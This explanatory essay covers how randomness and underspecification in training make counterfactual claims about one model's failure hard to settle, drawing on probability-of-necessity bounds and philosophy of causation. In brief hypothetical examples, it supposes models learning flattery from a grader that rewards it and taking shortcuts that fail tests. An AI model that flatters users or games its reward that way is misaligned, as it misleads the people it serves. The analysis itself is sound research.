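# Training randomness, underspecification and counterfactual claims about AI model failures

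## Where chance enters the training of a model

Training randomness is the variation among machine-learning models trained on the same data with the same procedure. Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model does well on a large set of examples, and the program makes some choices at random. Two runs can produce models that score alike on ordinary tests but behave differently on inputs those tests leave out. This matters when someone asks why a model failed. "The chatbot would not have given that advice if the developer had filtered out those web pages" is a counterfactual claim. It is about a model that nobody trained, and training that model would also have involved random choices.

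### The steps of a training run

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it produces one model, meaning one set of values for the weights.

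Training starts with initialization, in which the program draws a starting value for each weight at random. If all the weights started equal, the units within a layer would receive the same updates and stay identical. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the starting weights of OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, were drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the tails cut off.

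The program then shuffles the training text and works through it in batches. For each batch it computes a loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually followed, and a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Then it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers call this gradient descent. The 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, processed about 8 million tokens per batch and 5.5 trillion tokens in its main training stage, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). That comes to more than 600,000 updates.

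The shuffle matters because each gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. Ettinger and colleagues ran one late stage of the 32-billion-weight model twice with different seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) and averaged the two resulting models. The averaged model beat one run by 2.9 points on mathematics and the other by 1.6, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) reports on two branches of a 2-billion-weight model that differed only in their shuffling seed. Their average scores across a set of benchmarks were nearly the same, 49.49 and 49.55, but one branch was better at general and professional knowledge and the other at mathematics and code.

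Some training procedures also use dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal outputs to zero. Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) likens dropout to training many different networks in parallel. Training for image models often adds data augmentation, in which the program randomly crops or flips each picture before using it.

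Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on general text, and developers often end it with a shorter phase on selected material, as in the Olmo case above. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then shapes its behavior. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. At any point the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

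Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance because the model trains on its own randomly drawn answers. In *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, an Olmo 3 model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforced or discouraged the behavior behind each answer according to its score relative to the group. If all eight answers score the same, the prompt contributes nothing. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent, and the model then learns nothing from the problem on that pass. Timing can also affect which answers the model trains on. In the post-training setup of *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), one process generates answers while another updates the weights, so the version of the weights that produces an answer can depend on how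 fast the machines run.

The last source of chance is the hardware. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits of the sum. Nondeterminism is the variation that remains when the seed, data and code are all fixed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that models still differed from run to run on such hardware after the researchers had removed every other source of chance, and that the differences disappeared on an ordinary processor.

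### What a seed fixes

Computers produce "random" numbers by formula, so the same seed gives the same sequence, and therefore the same initial weights or the same shuffle, provided that the code passes the seed to the part that needs it. In the experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled initialization and dropout but was never passed to the shuffling routine, so three runs with three different seeds all saw the data in the same order. Labels on published models can also be wrong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked a public set of small language models labeled as having the original model's data order but new initial weights, and found that they had the original initial weights too. Even so, by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original model's as those of models that had seen the data in a different order.

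That last finding fits the results of Summers and Dinneen (2021), who varied one source of chance at a time in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a small image classifier 100 times per source. Accuracy averaged about 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when only the low-level hardware operations varied. In each case, two models from the same set disagreed on between 10 and 11 percent of the test images. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced roughly as much variation, because training amplifies small differences. One pair of models that started with this tiny difference had accuracies of 41 and 31 percent after three passes through the data, though both finished near 90 percent.

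Most of the variation in outcome therefore remains even when most of the sources of randomness are held fixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this for very short training, using thousands of runs per condition. Varying only initialization, data order or augmentation produced 60 to 75 percent of the variance that resulted from varying all three together.

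The sources of chance also interact. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the initial weights and data order. They fine-tuned each network on a new task about angles between cities and tested it on combinations of cities that were not in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the pretraining losses were all within 5 percent of one another. They then paired the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original accuracy did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights, so good results depended on the pairing rather than on the initialization alone.

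### Chance in the answer and chance in the model

People who use a chatbot see a different kind of randomness. The wording of an answer changes when they ask the same question again, because a program draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread, and at temperature 0 the program takes the most probable token. The model's weights stay the same throughout. If a finished model gives a dangerous answer to 2 percent of requests, that rate is a property of this one model, and a tester can measure it by asking many times.

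Randomness in training affects which model a procedure produces. Another run of the same procedure might have produced a model with a failure rate of zero, or of 10 percent, and testing the first model can't reveal this without training again. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two versions of a small model from three seeds each and tested all six checkpoints on identical files, using temperature 0 to exclude random draws at answer time from the comparison.

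### Underspecification

Randomness explains why two training runs diverge, but both can produce models that look equally good only if the data leave more than one solution open. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning examples that resemble the training data but that the developer set aside for testing. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Such a system has many solutions but is not itself random, and chance enters only when one solution has to be picked.

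A model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. It takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example, the two inputs and the target are the same number, so (1, 1) has target 1 and (3, 3) has target 3. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit this data perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5) and (7, −6).

Let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient for w₁ is then the error times x₁, and the gradient for w₂ is the error times x₂. Since the inputs are equal, so are the gradients, and every update adds the same amount to both weights. Their sum moves toward 1 while their difference, w₁ − w₂, keeps its starting value. Here are two runs that train on the example (1, 1) with a step size of 0.25:

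| Update | Run A (w₁, w₂) | Run B (w₁, w₂) | Output on (1, 1) in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.4, −0.2) | (−0.3, 0.5) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.0) | (−0.1, 0.7) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.15) | (0.05, 0.85) | 0.9 |
| Limit | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.0 |

The two runs have the same loss at every step, and both finished models are perfect on any held-out example with equal inputs. But on the input (1, 0), run A's model outputs 0.8 and run B's outputs 0.1. The training data didn't determine how much each input should count, so that depended on the starting weights.

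Adding one training example with inputs (1, 0) and target 1 removes the difference between the two runs. The example's gradient is zero for w₂, so it changes only w₁, and the difference between the weights is no longer fixed. Only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 fit both kinds of example, so both runs end with those weights and answer 1. Adding more examples with equal inputs, however many, would not have changed either run's answer.

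Developers can also remove the effect of chance even when the data do not determine the answer. Many procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In the two-weight model, a little weight decay shrinks the difference between the weights until both runs end near (0.5, 0.5) and answer about 0.5. The runs agree because of the procedure, and the data still do not support that answer over 0.8 or 0.1. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, prove a similar result for a related two-weight model and find the pattern in image classifiers. With slow, plain gradient descent, test accuracy varied by 26.5 points depending on the size of the initial weights, even though every version fit its training data almost perfectly. A standard recipe that included weight decay reduced the spread to zero. They varied the scale of the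 initial weights rather than the individual draw, so the result does not show that a standard recipe makes all runs alike, and the 278 networks of Yang and Park are a reason not to assume it.

Underspecification also occurs outside toy algebra problems. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in its first weeks, when the growth rate can be estimated from infection counts, but how fast the disease spreads can't be separated from how long people stay infectious. Many pairs of values for these two quantities fit the counts equally well but lead to forecasts of the peak that differ by orders of magnitude.

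Other failures come from patterns in the training data rather than from questions the data leave open. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so a model had to use it to get the best possible score on them, and one would expect repeated training runs to produce models that rely on it too.

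### The investigator's problem

Suppose an answer below 0.2 on the input (1, 0) counts as a failure, and the procedure draws each starting weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The final answer is 0.5 plus half the starting difference, so about one run in five fails, as run B did. The run distribution is the spread of outcomes over repeated runs of one procedure on one dataset.

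Someone who says that run B's model would not have failed if the data had included (1, 0) with target 1 is justified, because with that example no starting point leads to failure. But suppose the investigator suspects X, a set of examples from a careless supplier, all with equal inputs. She deletes X and trains again from fresh starting weights, and the new model passes. With X still included, it would have passed four times in five. If she instead retrains without X from run B's own starting weights, (−0.3, 0.5), the model fails as before. "Without X it would not have failed" could therefore describe many reruns with different outcomes. Which of them does the investigator mean, and if the training could have gone either way, can her claim be true or false at all?

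## Causes of a kind of failure and causes of one failure

The investigator in the two-weight example could claim that the careless supplier's examples make models fail more often. This is a type-level claim, a claim that X changes how often training runs of a given kind produce a failure. She could also claim that the supplier's examples caused run B's model to fail, which is a token-level claim, about one particular model. Both claims are false in that example, since one run in five fails with or without the supplier's data, and run B's starting weights lead to failure either way. In other cases, one claim can be true while the other is false.

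The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates the distinction with smoking. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. "Jill's heavy smoking caused her to develop lung cancer" is about one woman, and it can only be true if Jill did smoke heavily and did develop lung cancer. A general claim doesn't imply that the cause or effect has ever occurred. Hitchcock's *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (1995) gives the example that eating a kilogram of uranium 235 causes death, which is true although nobody has ever died that way. Likewise, it may be true that training on a certain archive would make models more likely to reveal passwords, even if no developer has ever used it.

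### Can one claim support the other?

Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of claim are related. Hausman (2005), in *Causal Relata*, holds that causal relations exist only between particular events, and that a type-level claim is a generalization about them. An older tradition that goes back to David Hume holds that particular causal claims depend on general ones, so that Jill's smoking caused her cancer partly because smoking causes cancer. Eells (1991), in *Probabilistic Causality*, built a separate theory for each level and wrote, in a passage that Hitchcock quotes, that very little about either level can be inferred from the other.

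Cases in which one of the two claims is true and the other is false support Eells's position. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), a golfer hits the ball into a tree and it rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general. In an opposite case, from the encyclopedia's entry on probabilistic causation, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Suzy has a 50 percent chance of hitting it and Billy has a 90 percent chance, so Billy's throw raises the chance that the bottle breaks from 50 to 95 percent. Suzy's rock hits and Billy's misses, so Billy's throw did not break the bottle, though throws like his do break bottles in general.

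An investigator who shows that X doubles the failure rate has good reason to suspect X in a particular failure, but she still has to ask whether X caused it. More elaborate models of the general pattern don't remove this difficulty. In *Causal Bayes nets and token-causation*, Gebharter and Hüttemann (2025) discuss causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams of cause and effect with probabilities attached. They argue that these nets are abstract enough to fit roughly any current theory of token causation (the causation of particular events), and that this same abstractness limits attempts to identify token causes from them.

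### "Without X" needs an alternative

Hitchcock thinks Eells's separation goes too far, and his argument is useful for discussing the removal of training data. He discusses an example from the statistician I. J. Good. Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff at Sherlock Holmes, with a 90 percent chance of killing him. Watson can't see Holmes from the clifftop, so he pushes the boulder first, in a random direction, which cuts the chance to 10 percent. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. It seems right to say both that Watson's push caused the death and that pushes like his prevent deaths.

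On Hitchcock's account, the two statements do not conflict because they compare Watson's push with different alternatives. The push raised the chance of death compared with nobody touching the boulder, and lowered it compared with Moriarty pushing. Both comparisons hold for Watson's particular push and for pushes of that kind. Similarly, smoking a pack a day raises the risk of lung cancer compared with not smoking and lowers it compared with smoking two packs.

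The claim "Without those forum posts, the model would not have failed" also leaves the alternative unstated. It could be a corpus with the posts removed and not replaced, one with encyclopedia articles in their place, or one that keeps whichever of the posts pass a stricter filter. These are different data recipes and could have different failure rates. Similarly, a developer who drops a reward for confident answers might or might not replace it with a reward for accurate ones. In what follows, "without X" always means one stated alternative.

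### Averages over unlike runs

The same factor can also raise the risk in some circumstances and lower it in others. Eells required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background condition. Dupré (1990) rejects this requirement in *Probabilistic causality*. Dupré's counterexample, according to the encyclopedia, is a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. If doctors discovered such a gene, they would still say that smoking causes lung cancer. Dupré proposed that a cause should raise the probability of its effect in a sample that represents the whole population, which is what a randomized trial measures.

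Type-level claims about training are of Dupré's kind, because they compare failure rates across many runs. The initial weights and the order of the training data are background conditions too, so X can produce a failure in some runs and prevent one in others without this showing in the average.

### Two outcomes for every run

To state the token-level claim exactly, let u stand for everything that chance settles in a training run, including the initial weights, the order of the training data, the sampled answers and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Each u has two potential outcomes: whether the model fails if the developer trains with X, and whether it fails if the developer trains without X. This assumes that u is a definite thing that could stay the same while the data change. The assumption is open to doubt, but it gives the claim a clear meaning.

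Every u then belongs to one of four groups.

| With X | Without X | Effect of X in these runs | Share of all u |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | none | a |
| fails | passes | produces the failure | b |
| passes | fails | prevents a failure | c |
| passes | passes | none | d |

Let p be the failure rate with X and q the failure rate without it. From the table, p = a + b and q = a + c. A type-level claim is about p and q. The statement "this model would not have failed without X" is about which group that model's u belongs to. The developer trained the model with X and it failed, so its u is in group a or group b, and the statement is true if u is in group b.

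The probability of necessity, or PN, is the probability that a failure which occurred with X present would not have occurred had X been absent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the definition, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what data can reveal about it. They point out that epidemiologists ask for the same quantity when they attribute a case of disease to an exposure, as do courts when they assign responsibility. In the notation of the table, if the developer decides whether to include X without regard to u,

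PN = b / (a + b) = b / p.

PN is an average over failing models. If PN is 0.5, half of the models that fail with X would have passed without it. Each one either would have passed or would not, but an investigator who knows only that her model was trained with X and failed should assign a probability of 0.5 to each possibility.

PN also captures only one sense of "cause". In an example philosophers discuss, a hospital accidentally kills a dying patient with an overdose of morphine. The overdose caused her death, although her disease would soon have killed her anyway. A training corpus might similarly contain two large batches of the same bad advice, either of which is enough to make the model repeat it. Deleting only one batch would not prevent the failure, so each batch has a PN of zero, even though the model learned the advice from them. PN is the right quantity for determining whether removing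 X would have avoided the failure, but it can mislead an investigator who wants to know where the model picked up the behavior.

### What failure rates reveal about PN

Repeated training runs can measure p and q but can't measure b directly. These rates still limit the possible values of b if X is independent of u, which is the case when the developer draws fresh seeds without regard to whether the data include X. But if the developer drops a data source halfway through because the run is going badly, for example, then u affects whether X is present, and the two are not independent.

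Given independence, the limits follow from the table:

- b cannot exceed p, because every run in group b fails with X.
- b cannot exceed 1 − q, because every run in group b passes without X.
- b equals p − a, and a cannot exceed q, so b is at least p − q. It also can't be negative.

Dividing by p gives the bounds on PN:

max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p).

Tian and Pearl derive the same bounds by linear programming and show that they are sharp, meaning they cannot be narrowed without more assumptions. When p is larger than q, the lower bound is 1 − q/p, so it depends only on how many times more common failure is with X than without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned responsibility when an exposure more than doubles the risk. Doubling the risk makes the lower bound 0.5, so any larger increase meets the legal standard of "more probable than not". They call the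 practice conservative because PN can be well above its lower bound.

Suppose that 60 percent of runs fail with X and 30 percent fail without it, so p = 0.6 and q = 0.3. The lower bound on PN is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 0.5. The upper bound is 1, because (1 − 0.3)/0.6 is more than 1 and a probability can't be.

Both ends are possible. Let u be a single number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the model fail with X whenever u is below 0.6. Here are two ways in which the runs without X could turn out:

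| Range of u | With X | Without X, case 1 | Without X, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | fails | passes | passes |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.7 to 1 | passes | passes | fails |

In case 1, models trained without X fail when u is below 0.3. Half of the models that fail with X would have failed anyway, so PN is 0.5. In case 2, models trained without X fail when u is above 0.7. None of the models that fail with X would have failed without it, so PN is 1. In both cases, an investigator who trains as many models as she likes from fresh seeds will find failure rates of 60 percent with X and 30 percent without it.

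In case 2, X produces failures in 60 percent of runs and prevents them in another 30 percent. PN falls between the two extremes when the failures with X and the failures without X partly overlap. For instance, if failure without X occurs when u is between 0.45 and 0.75, a quarter of the models that fail with X would have failed without it, so PN is 0.75.

### No average effect

When p and q are both 0.3, X makes no difference to the failure rate, so the type-level claim is false. The bounds on PN are 0 and 1, so the rates give no information about the token-level claim. Suppose the model fails with X when u is below 0.3. If it also fails without X when u is below 0.3, X never changes the outcome and PN is 0. If it instead fails without X when u is above 0.7, every model that failed with X would have passed without it, and PN is 1.

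A single cause can have effects that cancel out. The encyclopedia's entry on the metaphysics of causation gives the example of birth control pills, which can cause blood clots but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. If the two effects balance, taking the pill doesn't change a woman's overall chance of a clot, even though the pill causes some clots. A batch of training text could likewise cause a bad habit in some training runs and crowd out another source of the habit in others.

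Whether a given u fails with X might also have no bearing on whether it fails without X. A model that failed with X would then fail without it at the ordinary rate q, and PN would be 1 − q. This is plausible because Summers and Dinneen found that the smallest possible change to one starting weight changed their finished image classifiers roughly as much as a new seed did, and deleting a data source is a much bigger change. However, they did not measure this kind of failure, and some failures may be less sensitive.

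If removing X scrambles the outcome and p and q are both 0.3, PN is 0.7, so the investigator could truthfully say of most failing models that they would have passed without X. But she could say the same about a harmless page chosen at random, if deleting it would scramble the outcome as thoroughly. Those models would have passed because the outcome was redrawn at random, so blaming X for the failure would be a mistake. A high PN is therefore only weak evidence against X unless p is also higher than q.

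The table below gives PN for several pairs of failure rates. The third row is for the two-weight model, where X is the decision to leave out the example (1, 0). The last row compares Watson's push with Moriarty's.

| p (with X) | q (without X) | Lowest possible PN | PN if the outcome is scrambled | Highest possible PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
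| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

When X raises the failure rate, the bounds are narrow if q is much smaller than p or if p is close to 1. If the failure never occurs without X, PN is 1, which is why it was safe to say that run B's model would have passed with (1, 0) in its data. If nearly all runs fail with X and almost as many fail without it, as in the fourth row, X was probably not necessary for any one failure.

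### When X never prevents a failure

Monotonicity is the assumption that X never prevents a failure, meaning that no u leads to a model that passes with X and fails without it. Epidemiologists call this "no prevention". It makes c equal to 0 in the table of four groups, so a = q, b = p − q, and PN equals its lower bound, (p − q)/p. With rates of 0.6 and 0.3, PN is 0.5, and with equal rates it is 0. If we treat each u as a background condition, monotonicity is close to the philosopher Brian Skyrms's proposal that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in at least one background condition and lower it in none.

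If the assumption is wrong, PN is higher than this formula gives. In general, PN = (p − q + c)/p, where c is the share of runs in which X prevents a failure. With rates of 0.6 and 0.3, PN rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if c is 0.06. The lower bound holds whether or not X ever prevents failures. At these rates, a critic can therefore claim that X was at least 50 percent likely to have been necessary without assuming monotonicity, which a developer would need to assume to claim that the chance was at most 50 percent.

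Monotonicity would hold for training data if X pushed every run in the same direction. Suppose a model fails when more than 2 percent of its answers to a set of medical questions are dangerous. If removing X would lower this percentage or leave it unchanged for every u, then no model that passes with X could fail without it. Documents that state the dangerous advice outright might act this way. A large mixed source, such as a whole web forum, is less likely to, because some of its posts may correct the advice in others. Removing X may also make room in a fixed training budget for other text, which could cause failures of its own.

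Monotonicity is most plausible for a reward signal that directly rewards the failing behavior. For example, a grader might give higher scores to flattering answers. Some runs may discover flattery early and others may not, but without the higher scores, training is less likely to strengthen it in any run. Monotonicity is harder to defend when the signal rewards finishing a task and the failure is one of several shortcuts. Without that reward, some runs might settle on a different shortcut that fails the same test.

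Monotonicity has to hold for every u, so even a strong average effect in one direction doesn't guarantee it. If small changes to the data change the outcome unpredictably, some models that narrowly pass with X will fail without it. The assumption is safer when the effect of X is large compared with the variation between runs. Failure rates can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. If q is higher than p, X must prevent failures in some runs, but if p is higher than q, as in both cases of the worked example, X may or may not.

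### Why more reruns leave the bounds in place

A million runs with X and a million without it would fix p and q almost exactly, but in the worked example PN could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. More runs wouldn't close the gap between these bounds, because each run reveals only one potential outcome for one u. A run with X shows whether that u fails with X, but not whether it would fail without X. Running new seeds adds more u's, each with one outcome still unknown.

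Medical researchers have the same problem, since a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. They can sometimes learn more by combining a randomized trial with records of what patients chose for themselves. In a made-up example from Tian and Pearl, Mr. A dies after taking a drug. In the trial, 1.6 percent of patients die with the drug and 1.4 percent without it, which gives a lower bound on PN of only 0.125. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 0.2 percent of users die, compared with 2.8 percent of non-users. The non-users who die make up 1.4 percent of all patients. According to the trial, that is also the share of all patients who would die without the drug. So none of the users would have died without it, which means the drug caused Mr. A's death.

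That inference works because patients choose the drug for reasons connected with their own prospects, and terminal patients in the example avoid it. A random number generator produces seeds independently of the data, so a developer's records of ordinary runs contain no such clue.

The investigator can also describe the failure more narrowly. Suppose her model gives dangerous advice and misspells a drug's name in a way that appears only in X. If 20 percent of runs with X produce advice with that misspelling and no run without X does, then PN for this narrower failure is 1. But this doesn't show that X was necessary for the dangerous advice, which the model might well have given without X, with the name spelled correctly. The answer in the morphine case also depends on how the outcome is described. If the overdose killed the patient on Monday and the disease would have killed her on Tuesday,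 the overdose was necessary for her death on Monday but not for her death by Tuesday. If a description is detailed enough to include the model's exact weights, nearly everything in the training data counts as necessary, because almost any change to the data would have produced different weights.

Grading failures by severity is a less drastic way to use such detail. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends PN to outcomes on an ordered scale and derives bounds that reduce to Tian and Pearl's when there are two outcomes. Monotonicity also narrows these bounds, but with more than two outcomes it does not always fix PN at a single value on its own.

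The investigator would need both outcomes for the same u to close the gap without new assumptions. She would have to train once with X and once without it, with everything settled by chance the same in both runs. She couldn't do this with a patient, but she can restart a computer program from the same seed. Whether that recovers the same u depends on whether there is a definite fact about what the random choices would have been in a run on different data.

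## Whether a claim about a rerun can be true when training is random

In the earlier example, 60 percent of training runs fail with X and 30 percent fail without it. An investigator with one failed model trained with X might say, "If the developer had left X out, this model would not have failed." Philosophers have argued for decades over whether such a sentence can be true when the outcome depends on chance. Their arguments are easiest to follow for chance like that in radioactive decay, where nothing determines the outcome in advance. Training is different because its random numbers come from a seed, but the seed determines less than one might expect.

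### When the model might still have failed

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in all the closest possible worlds in which A happens. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest worlds are those most like the actual one. If the developer had left X out, the run could have passed or failed, and worlds where it passes are no closer to ours than worlds where it fails. So "the model would have passed" and "the model would have failed" are both false. Hannikainen quotes Lewis's example of such a tie. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both could have been French or both Italian, and Lewis denied both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not.

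On Lewis's view, "the model might have failed" means the same as "it is not true that the model would have passed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this equivalence controversial. If Lewis is right, any real chance of failure without X, even one in a million, makes the investigator's claim false.

That seems far too strict. If quantum mechanics is right, a dropped cup has some tiny chance of not falling, so "if I dropped this cup, it would fall" would be false too. Lewis replied that such an outcome is a "quasi-miracle", a coincidence so remarkable that worlds containing it are less like ours and so don't make the claim false. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, objects that a hundred heads in a row from a fair coin is also remarkable. Lewis would then have to hold that nobody would ever get this result, even if they repeated the hundred tosses a googolplex times. Williams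 (2007) also finds the case against Lewis's original account strong, and proposes a different measure of closeness. Lewis's reply wouldn't help the investigator anyway, because a failure that occurs in 30 percent of runs is not remarkable.

Lewis's account also fits badly with how confident people are in such claims. An investigator who knows that 70 percent of runs without X pass might be 70 percent confident that her model would have passed without X. If Lewis is right, she should be certain that this claim is false. *Talking About Worlds* (Mandelkern 2018) argues from judgments of confidence that Lewis's link between "would" and "might" is mistaken. A defender of Lewis can answer that the investigator has confused her estimate of the chance that a run without X passes with her confidence that her own model would have passed.

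### Either it would or it would not

Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory evaluates the sentence at a single closest world. In any one world the model either passes or fails, so either it would have passed or it would have failed. Logicians call this principle conditional excluded middle. Sometimes several worlds seem equally close, as *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* finds for the two composers. Stalnaker holds that it is then indeterminate which of the two sentences is true, but still true that one of them is.

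Hájek quotes a story of Stalnaker's that supports this. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a thief steals it before Tweedledee and Tweedledum can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, Tweedledum is sure it landed tails, and one of them is right. In another version, the thief steals the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Here there is little reason to think either is right. A model that a developer trained without X and deleted before testing is like the tossed coin, while the investigator's comparison model is like the untossed coin.

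Hájek argues that the claim that the untossed coin would have landed heads is definitely false, not indeterminate, because it is definitely true that the coin might have landed tails. Followers of Stalnaker have to deny that these two statements conflict, as Mandelkern does.

Other philosophers hold that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed. *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* (Stefánsson 2017) proposes primitive modal facts, which make counterfactuals true without depending on anything more basic. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle implies that facts about what would have happened can vary independently of what actually happens, and accepts this result. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*. Such facts would be of little use to an investigator, because two failed models could have identical weights,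 logs and code and still differ in whether they would have passed without X, and no test could tell her which kind she had. Stalnaker's indeterminacy avoids this problem, but it leaves her claim that the model would have passed without X neither true nor false when some runs without X pass and others fail.

### Claims about chances instead

Hájek accepts the conclusion that Lewis tried to avoid, that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false. He argues that even a very high chance of an outcome does not make it true that the outcome would occur. Suppose a coin has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads. If that chance made it true that a toss would land heads, the same would hold for every toss in a series of 100 million, so all of them would land heads. But the chance of that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the expected number of tails is 100. By the same argument, if one run in a million fails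 without X, it is not true that a rerun without X would pass.

Hájek says the nearby truth is a claim about chances, such as "if the developer had left X out, the model would have had a 70 percent chance of passing." In everyday speech people round high chances up to certainty, which he considers a minor fault when the error is small. He replies to critics who find it incredible that competent speakers are wrong so often that what these speakers say is acceptable, and people mistake this for truth. By this reasoning, saying a model "would not have failed" is harmless shorthand if one training run in a thousand fails without X, but misleading if 30 percent do.

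Mellor (2018), in *Chances and Conditionals*, denies that a counterfactual is false just because the outcome had some chance of not happening. He argues that a single event can have a chance even if hidden variables settle what would have happened. Hájek's *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities* (2014) criticizes two other ways to keep probabilities without accepting his conclusion. Hannes Leitgeb counts a counterfactual as true when the chance of the outcome is high enough. As the coin series shows, he must then give up the rule that if each of several things would happen, all of them would. Dorothy Edgington holds that counterfactuals are neither true nor false, but that people can still be more or less confident in them.

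Claims about chances also have limits. Hájek points out that a description such as "the coin is tossed" can be too vague to fix a chance, since a coin tossed feebly an inch above the ground may not land heads half the time. Even when "without X" stands for one stated alternative, the 70 percent chance applies equally to every failed model trained with X, so the investigator learns nothing specific about her own model from it.

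### Raising the chance of a failure

*Postscripts to "Causation"* (Lewis, 1986) uses chances to explain what caused a single event. On this account, X caused a model's failure if the model failed and the chance of failure would have been much lower without X. Suppose someone wires a bomb to a device that may set it off at random. If the bomb explodes, wiring it up caused the explosion, however small the chance that the device would set it off, because an explosion would have been far less likely without the bomb. "Much lower" means lower by a large factor, and Lewis's examples are all drops by a factor of ten, such as from 10 percent to 1 percent. A drop in the failure rate from 60 percent to 3 percent would qualify, but it is doubtful whether a drop from 60 percent to 30 percent would.

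Chances change over time, so Lewis uses the chance just after the cause occurs. For training, this suggests starting from the last checkpoint before X appears in the data, then continuing many times with X and many times without it. This holds fixed the random events that had already happened in the actual run, so it is more specific to this model than a comparison of overall failure rates. It adds little if X is scattered through the corpus, because some of X will appear in the first few batches.

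Lewis considers the objection that raising an event's chance makes something only a probable cause of it. Suppose an event had an 88 percent chance with the supposed cause and would have had a 3 percent chance without it. The objector says there is a 97 percent probability that the event would not have happened without the supposed cause, and a 3 percent probability that it would have happened anyway, in which case the supposed cause did not cause it. Lewis replies that this assumes some hidden feature of the world settles which case is the actual one. If the outcome without the cause really is a matter of chance, there is no such feature.

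The rock-throwing example from the previous section is harder for Lewis to explain. If Suzy has only a 5 percent chance of hitting the bottle, Billy's throw raises the chance that it breaks from 5 percent to about 90, yet his throw is not the cause when only her rock hits. A defender of Lewis could describe the event more narrowly, for example as the bottle breaking on the side that Suzy's rock struck, which Billy's throw did not make more likely. An investigator faces the same problem when two sources could each have caused the same bad behavior in a model.

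### Does the seed settle the answer?

Lewis's reply to the objector works only if there is no hidden feature, but a computer seems to have one in the seed, which fixes all of a training program's random numbers. So perhaps the investigator's claim is true if a run without X from the same seed passes, and false if it fails.

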